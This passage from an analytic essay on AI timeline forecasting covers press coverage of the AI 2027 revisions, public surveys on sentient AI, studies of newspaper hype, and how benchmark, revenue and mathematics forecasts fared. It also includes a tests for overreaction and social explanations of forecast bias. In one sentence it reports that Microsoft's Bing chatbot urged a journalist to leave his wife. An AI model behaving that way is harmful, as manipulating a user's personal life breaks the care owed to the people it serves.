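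Outlets in other countries repeated *The Guardian*'s story. In Croatia, the headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* asked whether the AI apocalypse was being postponed. In Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* announced that AI's destruction of humanity had been postponed. Antena 3 in Romania kept the qualification that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected later dates. In Turkey, the summary of Ensonhaber's *Yapay zeka insanlığı ne zaman yok edecek* gave 2034 as the date for autonomous coding, but the text gave it as the date for superintelligence. Isshiki described the default output as a postponement of about four years, but warned that the dates were representative values from a probability model.

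The January version was still circulating nine months later. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had given AGI a deadline, adding, "Now he's moved it." Voss dated the change to January but mentioned neither of the later updates. He reported that Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved seven years, from 2027 to 2034, when it had moved two and a half. Kokotajlo had previously considered 2027 the most likely year, and 2034 was the date for superintelligence on Lifland's estimates. The article also put autonomous coding in the early 2030s, although Kokotajlo's latest median for an automated coder was then thirteen months away.

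People other than journalists also passed on old figures. In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland still gives the January medians and warns that they might soon move earlier. A few articles cannot establish how much less coverage the April and August updates received. That would require counting the stories about each revision.

The title may be one reason the later updates might spread less widely. Someone who believed that the authors had predicted AGI for 2027 would see any later date as a delay. April's move from late 2029 to mid-2028 would look like another postponement, even though the forecasters had become more confident. The reader would also need to know what an automated coder was to understand the change. The January story needed no such explanation, because everyone could compare 2034 with the year in the title. In November the authors used that year again in a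 headline announcing that the intelligence explosion would probably happen "in 2027 After All", although none of them had a median forecast that early when *AI 2027* came out.

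## How the press and the public changed their minds

Nobody knows whether the newspaper stories about the "delay" of *AI 2027* changed what readers expected, because pollsters have rarely asked the public more than once when it expects advanced AI. The main exception is a survey that began in 2021. For earlier decades, researchers have little except press coverage, such as the 1970 *Life* article, and they can't tell from it whether readers believed what they read.

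### When the public expects AI

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to "digital minds", runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. The survey asks people to guess how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient, meaning able to have experiences. The institute surveyed 3,500 people across one round in 2021 and two in 2023, and another 1,099 in November and December 2024.

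The survey team's summary, *Public opinion on AI safety*, reports that respondents expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, and that their median estimate in 2023 was five years away. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence all within two to five years.

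These dates are about twenty years earlier than the surveyed researchers' 2023 median for HLMI, but the questions concern different events. Most people would call a mouse sentient although it can't do any human job, and a machine might do every human job without feeling anything.

The AIMS question is also worded as if sentient AI will arrive. At the end of 2024, only 35% of the sample thought it was possible, while 25% thought it was not and 40% were unsure. So a five-year median does not mean that half of Americans firmly expected sentient AI by the end of the decade. People also tend to answer open questions like this with round numbers. If 52% of people answer "ten years" and 48% answer "five", the median is ten, but it drops to five if a few people in a hundred switch from "ten" to "five".

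People can also fear AI without expecting it soon. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Some supporters may think sentient AI is close, while others would want the ban however far off it was. Most other attitudes changed less than the publicity around ChatGPT might suggest. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) reported changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between answers from 2021 and 2023, excluding demographic questions.

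The institute ran the survey again in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no arrival dates from it, so the series stops just before the reversals of 2025. LEAP also surveys members of the public repeatedly, but it began too late to show how they reacted to ChatGPT.

### Newspapers before ChatGPT

Press coverage is easier to date than public opinion. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. They found very few until about 2016. The number peaked in 2019, fell, and surged in 2023 after ChatGPT launched.

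They also analysed 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, ending five months before the launch. Three trained coders recorded 40 features of the articles. They looked for "hype rhetoric" (extremely positive or grandiose expectations) and "disappointment rhetoric" (descriptions of AI falling short of expectations). The coders mostly agreed in a check on part of the sample.

Most articles expressed neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was the more common of the two. For example, the *New York Times* wrote of IBM's Watson that "the grand visions of the past are gone". More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, but 46% gave more weight to benefits than to drawbacks, and 37% did the reverse. Vicsek and colleagues call this a period of "disillusionment", in which expectations are modest but still more positive than negative.

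Nine in ten of the 208 articles were mainly about the present. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them were usually criticising unrealistic visions. Only five articles mentioned fears of massive job losses. Readers of these newspapers would seldom have seen a date for human-level AI.

The tone varied greatly with whom the journalist quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. This fits the idea that developers talk up their own work and journalists repeat what they say. But the planned tone could also determine whom journalists quote, since a journalist planning a friendly piece about a new product will call its makers, and one planning an investigation will call their critics.

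The press was disillusioned at a time when some forecasters, such as Metaculus users, were already moving their predicted dates for human-level AI much earlier. The newspapers' view was closer to that of the average machine-learning researcher, whose forecast had hardly changed since 2016. Journalists who relied on ordinary experts would have had little reason to report that human-level AI was approaching.

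### How the press received ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied how it became a public sensation, using three kinds of material:

- the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions that show how the companies changed their descriptions;
- public statements by 17 prominent people in or around the technology industry, such as Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton;
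- 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024, which he picked by hand from several hundred search results.

Bareis interpreted the language and imagery of this material instead of counting features, and identified four themes. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. The early ChatGPT's opening page read "Ask me anything", although it only predicted likely words and could not look anything up. Journalists then dwelt on how uncanny the chatbots were. In the best-known case, the *New York Times* writer Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.

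The press also described the companies' rivalry as a battle. Bareis found that this language came more from the newspaper than from the chief executives. Sundar Pichai of Google told the paper that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". The last theme was salvation or apocalypse, which peaked with the two open letters of 2023.

Hopeful and fearful writers often agreed about what AI could do. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examined 31 texts by technology commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release, and classed 13 as enthusiastic and 10 as catastrophist. One recurring theme was that machines were approaching human abilities or had already overtaken them in some areas. Readers of either camp could therefore have come to expect powerful AI soon.

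Bareis gives a convincing account of how the excitement spread, but his study can't show whether it was justified. He defines hype as the promotion of something whose value is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", so calling an expectation hype already assumes that it was wrong. His explanation also relies on opportunism, which explains the behavior of executives with a product to sell much better than that of Hinton, who gave technical reasons for changing his mind.

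The number of articles surged, but the two studies can't establish that the press swung from disillusionment to hype, because their methods differed. Vicsek and colleagues coded every article that met their criteria, while Bareis chose articles that focused on what chatbots could do and looked for the rhetoric behind the excitement. He would probably have found some hype in 2021 as well. Nobody has yet coded the later articles in the same way as the earlier ones, so we don't know how much the balance of hype and disappointment changed. Studies of the tone of later coverage also conflict. Vicsek and colleagues cite some in which risks became more prominent after ChatGPT and another in which positive coverage still dominated.

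Politicians repeated some of these expectations. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted one of the open letters on the risk of extinction. In May 2025 she said that people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Scientists and campaign groups criticised her for hype. Her forecast is too vague to score because AI could "approach" human reasoning without matching it. Within months, many forecasters were moving their own dates later.

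### GPT-5 and the end of progress

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted a very different story, which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes as circulating mainly among journalists and academics. In his account, the story was that GPT-5 was a massive failure, which showed that progress had more or less stopped, and that AI companies might soon go bankrupt because AI did not make people more productive and cost more to supply than customers would pay. Wiblin considers all this completely misguided. He does not quote or count any articles, so his description is weak evidence of how common the story was.

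The claim that progress had stopped was wrong, because GPT-5 was on the faster trend in Epoch AI's index. Wiblin concedes there are few data points for 2022 and 2023, so progress may have been steady over the whole period instead of speeding up, but in either case it had not stopped.

If models improve at a steady rate, one released four months after its predecessor will show only a third of the gain of one released after a year. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen much of the improvement. Anyone who expected GPT-5 to be as big a leap as GPT-4 would have been disappointed, even though it was exactly where the trend predicted.

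The sceptics had better evidence about usefulness. The models still failed at everyday errands and did not learn on the job, and most workplaces had changed little. Wiblin thinks people responded to the gap between demonstrations and daily life by trusting their own judgement of whether AI helped them. Test scores can't show that this judgement was mistaken, but AI companies' fast-growing revenue is better evidence against it.

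Wiblin, who used AI for hours a day, suggests that some critics had given up on it early or never paid for the best models. That may be true, but a person whose work AI could not do would have reached the same conclusion even with the best model available.

Wiblin says that AI companies earned more from each additional customer than it cost to serve them, which contradicts the claim that they sold AI below cost. But the companies also had to pay for research staff, marketing and the training of new models, so they could still lose money overall. The sceptics were right that the business was not yet secure, but a company's losses are not evidence about whether its next model will be better.

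### Capability, coverage or personal use

Public expectations might follow what AI can do, what the press says about it, or what people experience when they use it. ChatGPT's release is a poor test of these explanations because all three changed at once. The models had improved, press coverage surged, and the product gained 100 million users by February 2023. Public forecasts moved earlier that year, which any of the three could explain.

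The table compares when each group changed its mind.

| Period | US newspapers | Metaculus, general AI | Surveyed researchers, HLMI | US public, sentient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to mid-2022 | Fewer articles than in 2019, and more disappointment than hype in the last year | Much earlier | Almost unchanged since 2016 | One poll, so no trend |
| 2023 and 2024 | Surge in articles | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier in 2023 than in 2021 |
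| Second half of 2025 | Some reports of a stall | Later | No survey results | No published dates |

Data on the public's forecasts are missing for the two most informative periods, when the possible causes moved in different directions. In 2021 and early 2022, models were improving, but newspapers paid less attention and few people had used a chatbot. In late 2025, models were improving and revenue was growing, but part of the press reported a stall. If the public's forecasts moved to later dates that autumn, press coverage would be the most likely cause, whereas capability or personal use would be the most likely cause of a move to earlier dates. The 2025 AIMS survey could help to settle this, depending on the month in which the institute collected the answers.

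Personal use can't explain all of the public's early dates. At the end of 2024, only 29% of the representative AIMS sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or an AI, and 48% reported no experience with either. If everyone in that sample gave a date and the median was still five years or less, at least 21% gave a date that early without having talked to a robot or an AI. Those people must have got the idea elsewhere, such as from the news, films or friends.

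Pauketat and colleagues also put the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. This group was far more likely than the representative sample to have talked to an AI (64% had), but less likely to believe that sentient AI already existed (11%, compared with 17%). Using AI may have made them more sceptical about it, but they were also better educated, more liberal and less religious, which could also explain the difference.

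Another result from the same data shows how misleading such a comparison can be. People who read or watched more about AI tended to feel more moral concern for AIs. The Prolific group read and watched more about AI than the representative sample did, yet felt less concern. The measured characteristics explained only about 4% of that difference. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start using AI to learn how using it changes their expectations.

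Using AI may also change people's opinions suddenly when progress is steady. When confidence returned in early 2026, Wiblin suggested that models had become useful enough for many workplaces to adopt, and that this could feel like faster progress even if progress had not sped up. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the AI succeeds 20% of the time, trying it first takes 15 + 0.8 × 60 = 63 minutes on average, which is slower than doing the task without it. If the success rate rises to 30%, the average falls to 57 minutes, and the AI is worth using. The user would see a useless model become useful after its success rate rose by only ten percentage points.

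Programmers were among the first to report such a change, partly because they can easily check whether a program works. In a job where checking takes 50 minutes instead of 15, the same AI would have to succeed more than 83% of the time to be worth trying. People in the two jobs could honestly disagree about whether AI had improved, even if they used the same model in the same week.

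## How accurate the recent forecasts were, and whether forecasters overreacted

It is too early to score forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but many predictions about test scores, company revenue and jobs can already be checked. On most of the technical questions, AI progressed faster than the typical forecaster expected. But several well-known predictions by company leaders did not come true by the dates they gave.

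### Test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel allows the most direct comparison between groups, because they all answer the same questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists. The largest group was research staff at think tanks, and the rest were economists and people from industry, so LEAP's "median expert" has a different background from the conference authors who answer ESPAI.

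In late 2025 the panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd, who reviewed recent forecasts in October 2026, gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

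The 33% and 53% figures can both be right. The institute treated 33% as a minimum because a better model might still come along. According to a reader's comment under its report, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems. A score of 53% on the same set would mean eight solved, so the most likely explanation is that another model solved eight. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, also reports a 53% score, but that was for the best model on problems of medium difficulty, and that model scored zero on the hard ones.

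The test is so short that each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The same reader pointed out that the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one hard problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. The best single score therefore jumped from 7% to 33%, while the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to five. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but progress was less abrupt than it appears from the scores.

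Forecasts were further off for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between. If some of the recorded answers had been wrong, models would have lost marks for right ones. But the score had passed Todd's 2026 forecast a year early, before the correction. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

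The panel forecast METR's time horizons much more recently. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task the best model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

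The experts seem to have extrapolated an old trend. Their forecast had the time horizon growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which is a doubling every seven months, METR's first estimate of the pace. Kokotajlo was already assuming a doubling every four months, which would take the horizon from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The experts apparently also expected a slowdown later. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, whereas doubling every seven months would get there in September 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

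One group did much better. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked 421 people, mostly its own followers, to forecast the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with events:

| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
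| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Where there are two starting values, OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering.)

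Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so the forecasters were slightly underconfident. On revenue, only 58% did.

Within this group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the five tests than those who expected it later, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = 0.39). The scores therefore don't show that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better.

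### Revenue, jobs and the wider economy

Part of the error on revenue came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given them only about $19 billion, far below the outcome.

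Forecasters then made the same mistake about 2026. The superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but according to Todd it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may have been too high.

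Todd reports that, despite this revenue growth, AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

### A famous problem in mathematics

ESPAI's forecast for mathematics may turn out to be the largest single miss. Todd reports that in December 2024 its respondents' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. LEAP's experts were less sceptical, but they answered an easier question. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by December 2027. He credits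 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Formal validation could take several years.

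The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also dispute how OpenAI reached its result. They had worked on the problem for about a year and allege that the company found out about their work and raced to publish first, as Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports. If the models built on their research, the result would still be remarkable, but closer to the assistance that LEAP asked about than to a solution by AI alone.

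On the constant-chance model, a forecaster whose median is 29 years away gives the event about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. If the proof holds, that was a bad forecast, but Todd picked it out after the result was known. ESPAI has asked about more than 30 tasks, so a well-calibrated group should expect one or two surprises of this size.

Other results make it harder to dismiss this one as a fluke. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that, by one ranking, they settle 90 of the 500 most important open problems. OpenAI has withdrawn three, and mathematicians will need a long time to read the rest.

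### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, comes to nearly the opposite verdict from Todd's. It grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven. Four had missed:

- Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
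- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years.

The one successful forecast was by the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

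The site's method is strict, and it doesn't quite fit Hinton's case. It marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024. The increase refutes his advice to students but not his claim about deep learning, since a hospital may need more radiologists even if a program reads some scans better than they do.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took between six and 18. He and the site can agree on the facts but judge them differently, because the site counts an event that arrives a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss. The better standard depends on how the forecast is used. A company that cut its hiring of programmers in early 2025 because of what Amodei said would have suffered from the delay. A year matters much less to someone deciding whether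 Amodei or a researcher with a median of 2050 understands the technology better. Musk's prediction doesn't yet count as a near miss even by Todd's standard, because it was still unfulfilled eight months after its deadline.

### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

Todd has a stake in his conclusion, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. His review finds the opposite of what those critics claimed. He admits some errors, including two clear misses among five formal forecasts on LEAP, but in both he predicted slower progress than occurred, which also supports his case.

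The date of his review also favoured it. Most of the forecasts he discusses were for the end of 2026, and he published on 24 October. If AI has already beaten a forecast by then, it was too low and he can count it. If AI is still short of a forecast, it may yet turn out right, so nobody can count it as too high until January. A review at that time will find more underestimates than overestimates even if forecasters made equal numbers of both. (The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are so large that this can't explain them.)

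AI Forecast Ledger selects prominent predictions, which biases its sample in the opposite direction, because predictions usually become prominent by being extreme. Whether the gold medal counts as a forecasting success depends on whose forecast is scored. The site counts it as a success for Yudkowsky, but it was a bad failure for both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given a gold medal by that date a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

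That tournament is the best check on the choice of questions, because the organisers wrote them all years in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to be settled. Four concerned AI: the Olympiad, and scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, so they did not simply distrust new technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (specialists) of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

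Improvements in the same language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be. They fit Todd's ranking, in which superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and experts did better. But on LEAP's time-horizon question, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

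Neither group's members, as individuals, beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute also had success extending a trend. In 2025, its paper *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through language models' forecasting scores and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Metaculus's professional forecasters finished ahead of the bots in a separate contest that summer, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the margin was far too small to rule out chance.

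### The slow view after the misses

None of this has led the median expert to expect AGI soon. In spring 2026, LEAP's median was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Murphy and colleagues had already noted that the panel's forecasts were much more conservative than what AI company leaders were saying.

The tournament gives little reason to discount these dates on the grounds that the same people were wrong about test scores. Its organisers found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those beliefs concern risk rather than dates, but the pattern was much the same for dates among AI Digest's respondents. A panelist could also accept every score in this section and keep 2050 as her date, because LEAP's strict definition of AGI covers far more than mathematics and programming.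 But she could no longer base that date on the slow progress in those two fields that she forecast in 2025.

LEAP also asked its panelists to consider three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and estimate what share of the panel would later judge each one the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios, then revised its report after critics, including titotal, explained the difference. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

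### A test for overreaction

Forecasters who keep making errors in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly to evidence. But in 2025 and 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suspected the opposite, that people were moving their AGI dates too far in response to each piece of news. Augenblick and Rabin's paper, mentioned earlier, gives a way to test for overreaction without knowing whether the forecasts were right.

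The test compares two quantities. One is movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability *p*. The other is the fall in her uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when she is certain. For a rational forecaster the two are equal on average:

expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*).

To see why, take a single revision from *p*₀ to *p*₁. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of her own revision, so the average of *p*₁ is *p*₀. The average squared change is then the average of *p*₁² minus *p*₀². The average fall in uncertainty is

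(*p*₀ − *p*₀²) − (average of *p*₁ − average of *p*₁²),

and because *p*₀ and the average of *p*₁ cancel, the same amount is left. Adding up many revisions gives the general result. If people move more than this on average, they are reacting to noise as if it were information. If they move less, they are too slow to learn.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by some fixed date at 30%, then 45%, then 30%, then 45%. Each change is 0.15, so her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.15² = 0.0675. Her uncertainty rose by 0.0375, from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Moving that much while becoming less sure looks like overreaction.

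She may have followed the path above without making a mistake. Suppose that at 30% she is waiting for a result that has a two-in-three chance of raising her probability to 45% and a one-in-three chance of ruling the event out. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 30%, as it should be. At 45% she waits for a second result, which is equally likely to take her to 60% or back to 30%, and then for another test like the first. The chance that she follows the path above is 2/3 × 1/2 × 2/3, or about 22%, even though she updates correctly at each step. On the other paths she often moves a long way and ends up surer. For example, if the first result rules the event out, her movement is 0.09 and her uncertainty falls by 0.21. The equation holds only for the average over all possible paths, so a single path can't show that she overreacted.

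### What the test finds for AI forecasts

Metaculus looks most like a case of overreaction, because its median date for general AI moved 28 months later between the start of 2025 and early 2026, then moved back. The passage of time alone could account for about a year of those 28 months, so median dates can't be used directly to test for overreaction.

To compare the medians, we can convert them into probabilities of AGI by one fixed date. At the start of 2025 the median was July 2031, so the forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance by then. If we assume a constant yearly chance of AGI behind each median, their probability of AGI by July 2031 was 38% in early 2026 and 55% in late October. The passage of time without AGI would by itself have lowered it from 50% to 44%. The reversal that commentators discussed so much in 2025 was therefore a fall of 12 percentage points, half of which can be explained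 by the passage of time.

Movement along this path is 0.12² + 0.17² = 0.043, while uncertainty fell by only 0.0025. This gap suggests overreaction, and it comes entirely from the recovery in 2026. But this is again a single path, examined only because it reversed. It has just three readings, and the conversion assumes a shape that the real distributions don't quite have. The amount of movement isn't alarming either. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% accumulates 0.25 of movement on average before the question is settled, and these forecasters accumulated about a sixth of that in more than a quarter of the time.

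A proper test would need the full forecasting histories of many forecasters on many questions, including unrelated ones. Unrelated questions are hard to find in AI because forecasts of mathematics, programming, revenue and AGI all move together when a strong new model comes out. A hundred questions may therefore contain little more information than a handful.

Questions with known answers give some direct evidence of accuracy. While AI Digest was collecting forecasts, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. This was a slight overreaction, as Epoch AI says, but the forecasters who reacted got much closer to the result.

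Some people reacted more strongly to o3's FrontierMath score. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, recalls being "really freaked out" by it. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician behind the test, was also shocked, and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the Olympiad. After trying a smaller version of the model, the employee decided that they had both overreacted. Epoch AI later measured o3's score at nearer 19% than 25%. They had expected too much of o3, but perhaps not of AI progress over the next two years. In July 2025 another AI reached the gold-medal standard, and by the following September the best FrontierMath score was 94%.

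Answers to LEAP's repeated question about AI's social impact in 2040 show no sign of wild swings. The superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points out of 10, about twice as much as the experts did, while the public raised theirs by 0.07. The superforecasters' most common choice was "technology of the decade", on the level of the credit card, in 2025, but by spring it had become "technology of the century", on the level of electricity.

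## Social explanations tested against the cases

Forecasters may react slowly, as most did to test scores, or overreact, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. They may be an unusual group of people, gain something from a particular forecast, or listen to one another. To explain cycles of confidence, a social explanation must account for changes in expected dates as well as for dates that were always too early. It must also explain the changes better than the simpler explanation that many people saw the same evidence at about the same time.

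### Selection into the field and into print

AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to enter the field. If they are, the resulting bias can grow further when some of them publish their forecasts.

Suppose a group of people are equally well informed about AI, and half of them expect human-level machines before 2050. If the optimists are three times as likely to become AI researchers, they will make up three quarters of the field. If optimistic researchers are then three times as likely to publish a date, they will write nine tenths of the published forecasts. These two selection effects would make the published forecasts much more optimistic than the group as a whole, even if nobody reasoned badly.

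This bias matters less if forecasters follow an explicit procedure that others can check. Few have, and even the detailed models behind *AI 2027* relied on inputs that the forecasters chose by judgement. AI Impacts treats the differences between groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the bias. That limit is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Surveys do not remove the bias, because 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers.

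Selection explains well why the best-known forecasts of the 1960s were bolder than Michie's survey of 1972, and why the futurists of the 1990s gave such early dates. It explains changes over time poorly, because the bias stays the same from year to year unless there is a change in who enters the field and publishes. In the example, if optimists became no more willing to publish than everyone else, their share of the forecasts would fall from 90% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. Something similar may have happened in the 1980s, when a researcher who gave a date for human-level AI risked looking foolish.

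A change in who makes the forecasts cannot explain the swings of 2025 and 2026, because the same named people moved their dates later and then earlier. Such a change could have contributed to the thirteen-year shift in surveyed researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023 only if a great many optimists had joined the field within fourteen months.

Even the differences between groups may reflect knowledge rather than temperament, as AI Impacts concedes. A survey could separate the two by asking students for their forecasts before they choose a speciality and again some years later. If selection contributes to the differences, future AGI researchers would already give earlier dates than their peers the first time they were asked.

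### Money, careers and reputation

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that claims of near-term AGI keep money flowing into the data centres that the largest companies need. It contrasts the companies' statements with a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The contrast is real, but the survey asked whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher who expected somebody to invent a better method within five years could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100.

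Galanos has more direct evidence that money affects what researchers say. Of the 25 British AI specialists he interviewed, mostly between 2017 and 2019, many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. They also worried that hype could harm their work by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Some tailored their proposals to whatever the government's funding strategy favoured. But these exaggerations were presumably about what a project would achieve, not when human-level AI would arrive.

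During the expert systems boom, promoters had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but they promised what buyers and governments wanted, which was not human-level AI. In the 2020s, some investors have been funding work on AGI itself. Financial incentives therefore encourage forecasts of early dates only when funders care about those dates.

If incentives drive the dates, people who gain more from early dates should give earlier ones than people with the same information and nothing to gain. Company leaders gave much earlier dates than surveyed researchers, but their knowledge of unpublished results and their choice to run AI companies might also explain the gap. Changes in the dates are harder to attribute to money. Metaculus users and ESPAI respondents, most of whom gain nothing from an early date, moved in the same direction as the leaders between 2022 and 2024. Hinton changed to an earlier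 date as he left a well-paid job, and Amodei changed to a later one in 2025, when his company still depended on investors.

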